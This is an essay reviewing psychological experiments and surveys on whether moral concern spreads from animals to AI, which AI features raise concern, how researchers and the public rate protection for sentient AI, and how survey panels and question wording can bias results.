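A fuller experiment would describe the same individual as made of either cells or silicon, and give participants either strong or weak evidence that it can feel. Participants would then rate how likely it is to feel and how much it matters. If doubt about whether it can feel explains low concern, participants should show equal concern for the two versions when they think them equally likely to feel. If people devalue non-biological minds as such, they should still show less concern for the silicon version.

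The researchers could present the two beings as equally likely to feel, without having to convince anyone that the AI does. For example, they could describe a newly discovered sea creature and an AI, and say that experts give each a 50% chance of feeling pain. Participants might still think the creature is more likely to feel pain, so the researchers would have to ask about that too. Some might also favour the creature just because it is alive, whether or not it feels anything.

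## Experiments: does concern for one kind of being spread to another?

In the AIMS survey, people who cared more about animals also tended to care more about AI. This could be moral spillover, with concern for animals spreading to sentient machines, or the two concerns could share a cause. For example, people who are open to outsiders in general might care about both animals and AIs, even if neither concern influenced the other. A habit of agreeing with survey statements could also produce the correlation.

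Researchers can separate these explanations by raising concern for animals in a random half of the participants before measuring everyone's concern for AI. Random assignment spreads open-minded people, and people who tend to agree with any survey statement, about evenly across the two groups, so neither trait is likely to explain a difference between them. If concern spreads, the group prompted to care about animals should also care more about AI.

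The treatment has to be narrow, though. A film about pigs that made viewers more compassionate toward everyone would raise concern for AI even if no concern had spread from pigs. Researchers can check for this by also measuring concern for an unrelated group, such as refugees. If that rose just as much, general compassion would be the likelier explanation.

Such experiments also need many participants, because any spillover is probably smaller than the change that causes it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a film raises concern for pigs by 0.30 standard deviations and that 30% of this carries over to AI. Concern for AI would rise by only 0.09 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% threshold, each group would need about

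$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.09^2} \approx 1{,}900 \text{ people}$$

### Taking the perspective of a pig or a digital mind

Imagining another person's feelings can improve attitudes to human outgroups. In *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023) tested whether it can also improve attitudes to animals and AI. In one experiment, 271 Americans read about a farmed pig that lived in a crowded indoor space until it was slaughtered. In the other, 273 Americans read about an emulation, a software copy of a human brain, that worked in a factory under unpleasant conditions until people shut it down as obsolete.

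The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. They told one group to imagine how the pig or emulation felt, told another to stay objective and detached, and gave the third no extra instructions. The table shows the average scores, all on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Imagine its feelings | No instructions | Stay objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for farmed pigs | 5.12 | 4.72 | 4.93 |
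| Concern for all farmed animals | 5.13 | 4.89 | 5.00 |
| Speciesism | 2.98 | 3.27 | 2.86 |
| Concern for emulations | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.04 |
| Substratism | 3.96 | 4.14 | 4.16 |

The three groups did not differ significantly on any measure, even though participants followed the instructions. Those who tried to imagine the pig's feelings rated their focus on those feelings at 4.17 out of 5, compared with 2.73 among those who tried to stay objective.

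With about 90 people in each group, the experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so they could have missed a modest benefit from imagining the pig's feelings. The results showed no sign of a benefit for emulations, perhaps because participants found that story hard to believe (2.51 out of 5 for believability, compared with 4.32 for the pig story). All participants read the story, so the experiments tested only the effect of the instructions. The story itself may have raised concern in all three groups.

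Ladak and colleagues still conclude that taking a being's perspective raises concern in two ways, by increasing compassion and by making people feel closer to the being. They suggest that the overall effect was near zero because staying objective also helps, perhaps by letting people reason that species or material is morally irrelevant. In their analysis of the emulation experiment, staying objective lowered concern by .07 through reduced compassion and by .05 through reduced closeness, compared with perspective taking, but raised it by .14 in some other way:

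$$-.07-.05+.14=.02$$

This explanation is doubtful because the researchers assigned the instructions at random but could not assign compassion. People who already cared about AIs probably felt more compassion for the emulation, which would link compassion to concern even if feeling compassion changed nobody's mind. The analysis would then show a false benefit from perspective taking and, because the overall effect was about zero, an offsetting false benefit from objectivity. The researchers advise caution about treating this part of the analysis as causal.

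They also examined how far any change spread from one pig to all animals and from one emulation to all artificial beings. The estimated effects through compassion and closeness extended to these broad groups, but these estimates have the same weakness. Participants also rated the groups one after another and may have wanted to seem consistent. Ratings of farmed pigs and of farmed animals in general correlated at .91, so participants barely distinguished between the two.

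Neither experiment tested whether concern spreads between animals and AI. Participants in the pig experiment also rated dogs, other people, family, trees and rocks, but no AIs. Participants in the emulation experiment rated farmed pigs, but the researchers averaged these ratings with those for dogs, people, family, trees and rocks, and used the average only to control for general concern.

This control made little difference to the estimates for AI but reduced those for animals by about a third, so part of the apparent gain for animals may have been general warmth. The data are public, so anyone could analyse the ratings of pigs in the emulation experiment separately. They would probably find little effect, because the instructions did not raise concern for emulations and so there was no increase that could spread to pigs.

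### Features that make harming an AI seem worse

Changing the AI's description makes more difference than changing the reader's instructions. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, asked 1,163 Americans which of two imaginary AIs it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each participant made 13 such choices and saw seven of 11 possible features, whose levels varied at random. This method, called a conjoint experiment, estimates the effect of one feature averaged over many combinations of the others.

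The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that participants picked an AI as the one it was worse to harm. Unless otherwise noted, it compares AIs that have the feature "to a great extent" with AIs that do not have it at all.

| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
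| Human-like body, compared with no body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Made for companionship, compared with entertainment | 11.5 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts without human control | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Highly intelligent, compared with somewhat intelligent | 8.4 |

Since participants always chose one of the two AIs, these differences imply that they chose AIs that act on moral judgments to a great extent about 62% of the time, and AIs that do not act on them at all about 38% of the time.

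Ladak and colleagues call the top four features prosocial, meaning that these features help an AI interact well with people. The researchers suggest that people see AIs as threatening and so feel the most concern for those that show good intentions. Moral judgment and cooperation fit this explanation, but emotional expression is ambiguous. An AI that expresses fear or pain is not being especially friendly, though it may seem able to suffer. The high ranking of emotional expression therefore also supports the older view that concern depends mainly on whether a being seems to have feelings.

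Participants had to choose even if they thought harming either AI was acceptable. The results therefore show which AIs people put first, but not how much they care about any of them.

Several of these features have counterparts in research on animals. In *Cruel nature*, Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014) found that people give harmful animals lower moral standing, regardless of how intelligent the animals are or how much they can suffer. The main reason was concern for human welfare, which is similar to the explanation proposed for the advantage of prosocial AIs. People also rank animals and AIs partly by their use to humans. They tend to show less concern for animals they class as food, such as pigs, and they thought it worse to harm AI companions than AIs made for business, entertainment or experiments.

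Intelligence seems to raise concern for both animals and AI. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* cites evidence that people tend to give higher moral status to individuals with greater cognitive capacities. Intelligence had a small effect in the AI experiment, but every AI was at least somewhat intelligent, so the result does not show that intelligence matters less for AI. Similarity to humans may also matter for both. *Animal Images Database* predicts that it raises an animal's perceived moral worth, as do cuteness and a capacity for thought and feeling, and that danger and edibility also matter. Edibility has no obvious equivalent for AI, and the AI experiment did not test cuteness.

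The meaning of "harm" could also affect the comparison. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (Myers, Preston and Sanborn, 2025) found in three studies with 472 people that they judged torturing an animal worse than killing it. For humans, the difference was much smaller or reversed. The AI experiment did not specify a type of harm, and in a follow-up with 20 people, most took the word to cover both physical and psychological damage. Signs of emotion might have mattered even more if the question had been about torture.

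These similarities do not show that concern spreads. Someone could respond to a friendly dog and a friendly robot for the same reasons without either response influencing the other. This would be another kind of shared cause and could explain why people who respond strongly to signs of feeling care more about both animals and AI.

### Describing an AI as autonomous or sentient

Concern can also spread from one being to others of its kind. In their experiments, Pauketat and colleagues described a fictional AI assistant, Corion, and then asked people about robots and AIs in general. They varied only the assistant's autonomy in one experiment (254 people), only its sentience in another (256), and both in two larger ones (741 and 1,451).

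Besides concern for AIs, the researchers measured how harmful participants thought AIs might be and whether they supported banning advanced AI. The table shows the effects in standard deviations. Those for the two larger experiments are approximated from the published *F* statistics, using $d \approx 2\sqrt{F/N}$. Brackets mark estimates that narrowly missed statistical significance, and dashes mark effects that were clearly not significant.

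| Outcome | Autonomy (254) | Autonomy (741) | Autonomy (1,451) | Sentience (256) | Sentience (741) | Sentience (1,451) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs deserve good treatment | .44 | .22 | .24 | (.24) | .41 | .28 |
| Fairness applies to AIs | .33 | (.14) | .18 | .26 | .26 | .24 |
| AIs may be harmful | .28 | .24 | .11 | .32 | – | – |
| Support for bans | – | – | – | .30 | −.15 | – |

In the researchers' combined analysis, describing Corion as sentient had a larger average effect (0.90) than describing it as autonomous (0.70). But these averages include participants' views of Corion's own mind, which changed far more than their concern for AIs did. On the two measures of concern alone, the difference is small: weighting each experiment by its size gives about 0.28 for sentience and 0.22 for autonomy.

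*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* compares the modest effect of sentience on concern to the way people treat animals. Many people recognise that animals are sentient but treat them as if they mattered little, and people might do the same with AI.

Autonomy had a fairly weak effect in the conjoint experiment, less than half that of emotional expression, but here its effect was nearly as large as that of sentience. This is probably because the two experiments described autonomy differently. In the conjoint experiment, an autonomous AI was one that needed no human control, whereas Corion had its own goals and motivations, which suggest a mind.

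Describing Corion as autonomous also made AIs seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied autonomy. Describing it as sentient did so only in the smallest experiment. Perceived threat and moral concern can therefore rise together, which complicates the idea that people reserve concern for AIs that seem friendly. Concern might still have risen more if the autonomous AI had seemed safe.

The results for bans are less consistent. Describing Corion as sentient raised support in the smallest experiment and lowered it in the next. The researchers wondered whether news about ChatGPT or the explicit labels "autonomy" and "sentience" had affected the answers. They removed the labels from the largest experiment, where describing Corion as sentient made no difference. Each experiment measured several outcomes, so one or both of the earlier results could easily be due to chance.

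The effects on concern for AIs in general suggest that a single example can change views of the whole group. However, after reading about Corion, participants may have taken "robots/AIs" to mean AIs like Corion, in which case the description changed how they understood the question rather than their attitude. Every participant read a description of Corion, so the researchers cannot tell whether describing Corion as sentient raised concern or describing it as unfeeling lowered it.

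### Real dogs and robot dogs

The most direct evidence that concern spreads from animals to AI is Chernyak and Gary's 2016 finding that five- and seven-year-olds who had a dog at home treated a robot dog better than other children did. In their review *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction*, Manoli and Pauketat describe this study and suggest that spillover to AI might happen automatically, as part of people's social relationships.

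Chernyak and Gary designed their experiment to test whether children treat a robot dog better when it seems to move on its own than when a person controls it. Ladak and colleagues report that children did. But Chernyak and Gary could not randomly assign children to grow up with dogs, so their finding about pets is a correlation. Parents who get a dog may also teach their children to be gentle with everything. Children with dogs have also learned how to stroke and play with them, and may do the same with anything dog-shaped without caring what happens to it.

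Even if concern for real dogs did spread to the robot, it might not spread to AIs that look nothing like animals. Manoli and Pauketat make this point about language models, which have no body. A person who cares about dogs may feel for a robot that wags its tail far more easily than for a program that summarises documents.

Some studies have had the same children interact with a live dog and a robot animal. In one, described in *The Psychologist*, Gail Melson and colleagues filmed 72 children aged 7 to 15 playing for 45 minutes with an Aibo, a Sony robot dog, and for 45 minutes with an Australian Shepherd. In *Children's Evaluations of a Therapy Dog and Biomimetic Robot*, Barber, Somogyi and colleagues (2020) gave 11- and 12-year-olds separate sessions with a therapy dog and an animal-like robot.

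Comparing how children treat the two dogs on average shows only how they view each one. To test for spillover, researchers could randomly assign some children to play with the real dog first. If concern spreads, these children should then treat the robot better than children who meet the robot first. A second comparison group could start with an equally enjoyable game without an animal, to control for the effect of a good mood.

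Concern could also spread from robots to animals. *Influence of Animallike Affective Non-verbal Behavior on Children's Perceptions* proposes using animal-like robots to teach children that animals have minds and emotions, and so make them less accepting of cruelty to animals. But the study measured whether children accepted cruelty to the robot, so it could not show any benefit to animals. Children who saw the robot as more social were less accepting of cruelty to it, while those who thought it had greater mental abilities generally were not. Similarly, prosocial features matter for adults' moral concern.

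Most other research on spillover and AI doesn't involve animals. Manoli and Pauketat cite studies in which friendly contact with one robot improved attitudes toward robots in general, and another in which people who interacted with a more prosocial robot then gave more to other humans. They note that many of these studies were small and were about user experience rather than morality. None of them shows a lasting change in moral concern for AI.

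A 2017 Sentience Institute report found that some anti-slavery campaigners became early animal rights activists. Their concern for humans could have spread to animals, but people who devote their lives to such a movement may already oppose cruelty of every kind. This historical example is therefore no better than surveys for distinguishing spillover from a shared cause.

The review describes research on moral spillover toward AIs as "in its infancy". *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that researchers at the Sentience Institute are now studying spillover in interactions with robots in Japan, but it gives no results.

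None of the experiments above raised adults' concern for animals and then measured their concern for AI. Researchers could do this by showing a random half of several thousand adults a film about farmed pigs and the other half an unrelated film. A week later, they could ask the participants about AIs, pigs and refugees in an apparently separate survey, so participants would be less likely to guess the purpose and answer to please the researchers. The questions should cover both a pig-like robot and a chatbot. If concern rose only for the robot, its resemblance to a pig would probably explain the change, and concern for animals would poorly predict how people treat most AIs.

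## Protection for AI compared with protection for animals

When surveys ask what society or the law should protect, rather than how much people care, Americans favor far more protection for animals than for AI, even when the question specifies that the AI can feel. AI researchers also favor more protection for animals. Right-leaning respondents are less supportive of protecting AI. Surveys provide little evidence for the popular idea that animist traditions make East Asians more accepting of it.

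### AI researchers and the public

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) compared 582 AI researchers with 825 US adults, all surveyed in May 2024. The adults were recruited through Prolific and matched the US population on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. The researchers had published in leading AI conferences or journals in 2022. Of the 9,407 researchers invited, 6.2% took part, in return for a $50 voucher. The invitation gave the topic only as AI, so people with strong views on AI consciousness had no special reason to respond.

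In this survey, a being with subjective experience perceives the world from its own point of view and can have feelings such as pleasure and pain. This is broader than sentience, because an AI that saw colours but never enjoyed or disliked anything would arguably count as having subjective experience.

Respondents rated how much they agreed that society should protect the welfare of six groups "for their own sake". The table shows the percentage who agreed, with the percentage who agreed strongly in brackets.

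| Group | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98 (88) | 96 (88) |
| Animals | 91 (56) | 91 (73) |
| The environment | 90 (63) | 91 (73) |
| Businesses and organisations | 47 (13) | 49 (17) |
| AI with subjective experience | 46 (11) | 43 (16) |
| AI without subjective experience | 12 (3) | 22 (7) |

The 43% for AI probably includes people who have no moral concern for AI. The phrase "for their own sake" should exclude those who would protect robots only to keep humans from becoming cruel, but some respondents must have overlooked it or understood it differently. Nearly half of the public also agreed that businesses deserve protection for their own sake, and few people can think that a company feels anything.

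The two questions about AI show how much difference subjective experience makes. On a scale from −2 to 2, it raised the public's average from −0.58 to 0.10 and the researchers' average from −1.08 to 0.15. Animals averaged 1.61 and 1.43. Subjective experience therefore closed about a third of the gap between AI and animals for the public and half of it for the researchers:

$$\frac{0.10+0.58}{1.61+0.58}\approx .31 \qquad \frac{0.15+1.08}{1.43+1.08}\approx .49$$

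Either bias against AI or doubt that a machine could feel might explain the rest of the gap.

Support also depended on the kind of protection. Among the public, 55% agreed that an AI with subjective experience should receive the care people give their pets, 48% that the law should protect it from harm, and 36% that it should have some civil and political rights. But 85% agreed that it should have a responsibility to treat all other beings well. People rarely expect this of animals, so they seem to see such an AI partly as a member of society with duties.

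### The capacities that count

Respondents also rated how much each of eight capacities contributes to whether a being deserves moral consideration, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal). They were told that a being deserves moral consideration if it matters for its own sake. In an earlier question, they had estimated when AI would probably have each capacity, and the last two columns show how many answered "never".

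| Capacity | Importance, researchers | Importance, public | "Never", researchers | "Never", public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 2.96 | 2.80 | 26% | 52% |
| Pleasure and suffering | 2.93 | 2.76 | 21% | 47% |
| Self-awareness | 2.90 | 2.87 | 14% | 31% |
| Free will | 2.68 | 2.68 | 25% | 35% |
| Subjective experience | 2.65 | 2.65 | 12% | 24% |
| Motivation and action | 2.21 | 2.45 | 6% | 27% |
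| Perception and awareness | 1.92 | 2.67 | 2% | 18% |
| Intelligence | 1.58 | 2.35 | 1% | 6% |

Both groups thought feelings and self-awareness mattered more than intelligence, but the AI researchers distinguished between the capacities much more sharply. The groups differed significantly on only two capacities, perception and intelligence. Working with systems that classify images and solve problems may make AI researchers less inclined to see these abilities as morally important.

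The capacities people consider most important are largely the ones they doubt AI will ever have. Across the eight capacities, importance and the share answering "never" correlate at .87 for the researchers and .72 for the public. A person can therefore care a great deal about suffering and still show little concern for AI.

The median member of the public would need to be 67% confident that an AI has subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration, and the median researcher 65%. The median estimate of the chance that any such AI already existed was 5% among the public and 1% among researchers. For 2100, the estimates were 60% and 70%, close to the confidence people said they would need. But someone who expects such an AI to exist may still doubt that a particular chatbot has subjective experience.

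### Politics, gender and use of AI

Dreksler and colleagues examined five traits: age, gender, religiosity, politics and how often people used generative AI such as ChatGPT. These analyses were exploratory, and they did not correct for the number of tests.

In both groups, people further to the right supported protecting AI with subjective experience less. Among the public, women supported protecting animals and the environment more than men did. Dreksler and colleagues mention no such difference for AI, but they describe only some of their significant results.

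Members of the public who used AI more often were more supportive of protecting it, whether or not it had subjective experience. They were also more supportive of protecting businesses, but less likely to agree that governments should ban AI with subjective experience or that such an AI should be accountable for its actions. A favourable view of AI and the companies that make it would explain these results better than a general tendency to agree with survey statements.

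The researchers and the public differed significantly in their support for protecting animals and AI without subjective experience, but not AI with it. These comparisons did not control for demographics, and the groups were very different. Only 11% of the researchers who gave their gender as man or woman were women, compared with 51% of the public. Suppose that women score 0.4 standard deviations higher than men on the animal question, like the students in the 22-country survey. The difference in gender alone would then put the public ahead by

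$$(.51-.11)\times 0.4\times 0.77 \approx 0.12 \text{ points}$$

where 0.77 is the standard deviation of the answers. That is two thirds of the actual gap of 0.18. The true share is probably smaller, because a single question is noisier than the students' 20-item scale and usually shows a smaller gender gap.

For AI with subjective experience, controlling for demographics might instead show that the public is more supportive than AI researchers. The researchers were further to the left (averaging about 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.6 for the public) and used AI much more often. Both traits were associated with more support among the public, yet the researchers were no more supportive than the public overall. Other scientists will not be able to check this, because Dreksler and colleagues are removing the researchers' demographic details from the shared data to protect their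 anonymity.

### Legal protection in 2021

Martínez and Winter (2021) published a similar comparison, *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, before ChatGPT made chatbots popular. They asked 1,061 US adults from Prolific to rate, from 0 to 100, how much the law protects each of nine groups and how much it should. Respondents also judged whether each group includes at least some "persons" and whether it should be able to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases. Martínez and Winter described sentient AI as able to feel pleasure and pain and told respondents to assume it exists.

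| Group | Protection now | Protection wanted | Includes persons | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in the country | 62 | 94 | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 40 | 85 | 54% | 61% |
| Animals | 41 | 73 | 48% | 48% |
| Humans living in the next 100 years | 34 | 70 | 64% | 44% |
| Humans in other countries | 39 | 68 | 80% | 71% |
| Unions | 50 | 68 | 75% | 82% |
| Humans living later than that | 25 | 63 | 62% | 41% |
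| Sentient AI | 24 | 50 | 33% | 35% |
| Corporations | 80 | 48 | 54% | 67% |

Sentient AI ranked second to last in how much protection respondents wanted for it, and last on both questions about legal status. But support for legal status is a poor measure of moral concern. Respondents wanted to protect corporations least, yet two thirds would let them sue, probably because they knew that companies already go to court.

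Martínez and Winter suggest that people may see AI as even more neglected than other neglected groups, because respondents wanted it to have about twice the protection they thought it had. But a low starting point makes such a ratio large, and respondents wanted a smaller increase for AI (26 points) than for animals (32) or the environment (44).

Politics was the only trait that Martínez and Winter tested. Liberals wanted more protection for sentient AI than conservatives did and were more likely to say that it includes persons, but they were not significantly more willing to let it sue. The size of the difference in protection is unclear. The published coefficient is 47.9, but protection was measured from 0 to 100, so it could not rise by 47.9 points with each step on a seven-step political scale. The figure is probably the average for centrists.

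Each step toward the liberal end of the political scale raised the odds of saying yes to personhood by about 10%. If 33% of centrists said yes, about 27% of strong conservatives and 40% of strong liberals would, so most people at either end would still say no.

Chatbots do not seem to have changed these attitudes much by 2024. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the public's average for AI with subjective experience was about 53 in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, and the average for sentient AI was 50 in the earlier survey. The averages for animals were 90 and 73, respectively. The questions and answer formats differ too much to show a trend, but in both surveys AI was near the middle of the scale and well below animals.

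### Are East Asians more accepting of AI?

People often describe Japan as a country where humans and robots live in harmony. Gygi, in *Robot Companions*, notes that some anthropologists attribute this to an "animist unconscious" that lets people see life in robots and other manufactured objects. Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, teaches that spirits inhabit natural things, whereas Christianity separates humans more sharply from everything else.

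Surveys about rights give this idea little support. Martínez and Winter cite research in which only a minority of people in Japan, China and Thailand favoured any legal rights for robots, as in the United States. Harris and Anthis found five papers with surveys on whether artificial beings might deserve moral consideration in the future, two of them by Nakada. Agreement ranged from 9.4% to 70%, but the questions, nationalities and types of respondents varied too much to show any general trend. The 2026 study of minds and moral standing used the same design in six countries, none of them in East Asia.

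The comparison by Ikari and colleagues is better evidence because Americans and Japanese people judged the same scenes of robots being mistreated. Japanese respondents disapproved more than Americans, by 0.54 standard deviations, but did not score higher on animism, which counts against the animist explanation.

Supporters of the animist explanation could object that the questionnaire missed the relevant beliefs. Ikari and colleagues left out questions about divinity in nature because these were too specific to Shinto, and Japanese people might have scored higher on them. General religious belief was only weakly linked to disapproval, positively in Japan (β = .08) and negatively in the United States (−.07). It did not help predict disapproval once the researchers accounted for animism and anthropocentrism, the belief that humans are the most important beings.

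Ikari and colleagues instead call anthropocentrism the main driver of the difference between the countries. Americans did score higher on it, by about 0.34 standard deviations according to the published test statistic. But even the stronger American link between anthropocentrism and disapproval (−.22) would turn this into a difference of only

$$0.34\times .22\approx 0.07 \text{ standard deviations}$$

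or about a seventh of the gap. The link in Japan was much weaker. (The article calls it negative but prints a coefficient of .06, probably because a minus sign is missing.)

Familiarity does not explain why Japanese respondents disapproved of mistreating robots more than Americans did, since the two groups reported about equal exposure to robots and stories about them. Americans also rated themselves as much more empathetic, which should have made them disapprove more. Japanese respondents may object more strongly to destructive behaviour of any kind, or the translation may have made the scenes seem worse. Researchers could test the first possibility by adding scenes in which someone damages a bicycle or hurts a dog. If Japanese respondents disapproved more of those too, the gap would not be specific to robots.

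Other research suggests that beliefs about machines matter more than general animism. In a study by Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine, described by PsyPost, students of East Asian descent at a Canadian university expected to enjoy talking with a chatbot more than students of European descent did. The students of East Asian descent did not score higher on animism, but they attributed more consciousness to robots, which statistically accounted for part of the difference. In a second survey, adults in China and Japan were also more positive about chatbots than Americans were. Their stronger tendency to see human qualities in technology helped explain this difference, while exposure to technology did not fully explain it.

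These respondents only imagined talking to a chatbot, though, and enjoying such a conversation is different from having moral concern for the chatbot. Earlier results on attitudes to robots also conflict. In a 2006 study by Bartneck and colleagues, for example, Americans were more positive about robots than Japanese people were.

In the 23-country survey of speciesism, people in Eastern countries agreed more than Westerners with statements that put human needs first. This counts against the idea that animist traditions make people value non-humans in general, because such traditions should then also raise concern for animals. However, Eastern countries differ widely in religion, and average scores may not be comparable across cultures. A better test would be to ask people in many countries about animals, robots and chatbots, and measure their beliefs about each. Comparing only Japan and the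 United States cannot isolate the effect of religion, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

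## Two tests of the surveys themselves: who answers and what the answers mean

Surveys of moral concern are informative only if the people who answer resemble the people who don't and their answers express opinions they actually hold. Neither is certain. When the Sentience Institute gave two online panels the same questions about AI, the panels' answers differed on most of them. Americans' support for banning slaughterhouses fell from nearly half to about a sixth when researchers changed how they asked about it.

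### The same questions in two panels

In 2024, the AIMS researchers compared the Ipsos and Prolific panels, using Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. Pauketat and colleagues found statistically significant differences on 82% of the items, some of them substantial. For example, 66% of the Ipsos sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57% of the Prolific sample.

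The Prolific sample also scored lower on all six indices in the table. The last column gives an estimate, based on the published percentages, of the gap that would remain between people with the same measured background.

| Index | Ipsos | Prolific | Gap | Gap with equal backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind attributed to AI (0–100) | 45.61 | 40.62 | 4.99 | 7.20 |
| Moral concern for kinds of AI | 2.94 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
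| Treatment of sentient AI | 3.98 | 3.79 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Caution about sentient AI | 4.82 | 4.51 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Policies protecting sentient AI | 3.81 | 3.58 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Perceived threat from AI | 4.72 | 4.47 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The people in the two samples had very different backgrounds. In the Prolific sample, 6% had an income of $100,000 or more, compared with 47% in the Ipsos sample and 39% in the census. The Prolific sample was also less religious, and 64% of its members had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample.

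To find out whether such differences explained the gaps, Pauketat and colleagues used Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. This method starts with a separate regression for each sample. If α is a sample's starting level, β<sub>k</sub> is the slope for trait *k*, and *I* and *P* stand for Ipsos and Prolific, the gap between the averages is exactly

$$\bar{y}_I-\bar{y}_P=\sum_k \bar{\beta}_k(\bar{x}_{I,k}-\bar{x}_{P,k})+(\alpha_I-\alpha_P)+\sum_k(\beta_{I,k}-\beta_{P,k})\,\bar{x}_k$$

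where a bar over β<sub>k</sub> or *x*<sub>k</sub> without a sample letter means the average of the two samples' values. The first sum is the part that background explains. The rest is unexplained, because it comes from people with the same background answering differently.

Background explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern, or 0.02 points. On the treatment of sentient AI, Prolific members' backgrounds, including their greater exposure to AI, predicted a score 0.23 points higher than the Ipsos sample's. They scored 0.19 points lower, which leaves 0.42 points unexplained.

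### Why reweighting does not close the gap

Giving more weight to under-represented groups works only if the members who answered resemble those who didn't. In the example below, the percentages of people who have talked with an AI are close to the real ones, but the averages are invented.

| Has talked with an AI | Share of Ipsos | Ipsos average | Share of Prolific | Prolific average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
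| Yes | 30% | 3.1 | 65% | 2.6 |
| No | 70% | 2.9 | 35% | 2.4 |
| Everyone | | 2.96 | | 2.53 |

Reweighting the Prolific sample to match the Ipsos sample's mix of experience lowers the Prolific average to .30 × 2.6 + .70 × 2.4 = 2.46. The gap grows from 0.43 to 0.50 because reweighting reduces the influence of people who care more about AI, who were overrepresented in the Prolific sample.

The real data gave a similar result. After the researchers weighted both samples to the census, the gap in moral concern was still 0.43, and the gap on treatment grew from 0.19 to 0.23. The Prolific weights covered only age, sex and ethnicity, but a fuller set might not have narrowed the gaps. If the two samples had the same backgrounds, four of the six gaps in the first table would be wider.

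The cause of the gaps is unclear. Ipsos respondents scored higher on everything, showing more concern for AI but also more caution about it and a stronger sense of threat. A stronger tendency to agree with statements or choose high numbers would produce this pattern. Careless clicking explains it less well because it should pull averages toward the middle of the scale, and the Ipsos average for caution was further from the middle than the Prolific average. Beliefs about current AI may also matter. In the Prolific sample, 64% said that no sentient AI exists yet and 25% were not sure, compared with 45% and 38% in the Ipsos sample.

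Ipsos matched the census on more traits, so I would trust its averages more. But it also draws on panels that people sign up for, so both samples miss people who never join one. If the Ipsos figures are more accurate, surveys that used Prolific probably understate Americans' concern for AI. These include the survey of sixteen predictors, the 2021 survey of legal protection by Martínez and Winter, and the public sample that Dreksler and colleagues compared with AI researchers.

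### Does a biased average mean biased correlations?

A panel can give the wrong average level of concern and still correctly show which people care most. If Prolific members all scored 0.41 points lower than similar people elsewhere, every correlation would stay the same. In the decomposition, only the starting levels α would differ. If the slopes β also differed, age or politics would predict concern more strongly in one panel than in the other. The unexplained part of the gap combines both kinds of difference, so its size does not show whether the correlations hold in both panels.

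The way people join a panel can even create a correlation. Suppose half of a population cares about animals, half cares about AI, and the two concerns are unrelated. The four groups defined by these concerns then each make up a quarter of the population. The table shows how many of every 1,000 people in each group join each of three invented panels.

| What doubles the chance of joining | Cares about neither | Animals only | AI only | Both | Share of panel that cares about AI | Correlation in panel |
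|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each concern separately | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 67% | 0 |
| Only having both concerns | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60% | .17 |
| Having at least one concern | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 57% | −.17 |

The true level of concern for AI in this example is 50%. All three panels overstate it, and only the panel with the most biased average has the right correlation. A false correlation of .17 would matter because it is about as large as the real correlation between social dominance orientation and substratism. But most people probably join panels for the money, so selection on moral views is likely to be weaker than in this example.

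Techno-animism and substratism predicted concern for AI in both the Prolific survey of sixteen predictors and the AIMS survey, which used Ipsos. This offers some reassurance, but it is only a partial check because the same research group ran both surveys with similar items. A better check would be to compare the correlation between concern for animals and concern for AI in the two 2024 samples, whose data are public. With 1,099 and 1,510 respondents, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of .11 between the two correlations.

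### Half of Americans against slaughterhouses

Even a representative sample can give misleading answers. In October 2017, the Sentience Institute surveyed 1,094 US adults, recruited through Ipsos, about farming and food. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis, 2017) reports that 47.4% of those with an opinion agreed with "I support a ban on slaughterhouses." The researchers had expected between 15% and 42% to agree.

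Almost everyone (97.5%) also agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to do. If the same people had opinions on both statements, at least 44.9% (47.4 + 97.5 − 100) agreed with both, or about 95% of the 47.4% who wanted to ban slaughterhouses.

The survey had a demanding check for inattention, an obvious possible explanation for the surprising result. One question about donating to charity contained an instruction to choose four dollars, and respondents failed to follow it in 46.3% of all submissions. Anthis excluded these submissions, so the result comes from the more attentive respondents.

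The agricultural economist Bailey Norwood and his colleague Susan Murray, who ran a monthly food survey at Oklahoma State University, thought the figure "frankly seemed outrageous", given that more than 90% of Americans eat meat regularly. They suspected that many people did not know what a slaughterhouse is. As Norwood and Murray (2018), in *Food Demand Survey*, report, they repeated the questions almost exactly and found 47% support. They then asked the supporters whether they had been aware that slaughterhouses kill livestock for meat and that people could not eat meat without them. Of these supporters, 27.1% said no. Counting all of them as opponents lowers support to

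$$.47\times(1-.271)\approx .34$$

This figure could be too high or too low. The follow-up question explained what a slaughterhouse does, so respondents could avoid embarrassment by saying they had already known. But some of those who had not known might still have supported the ban after learning more, and nobody asked them.

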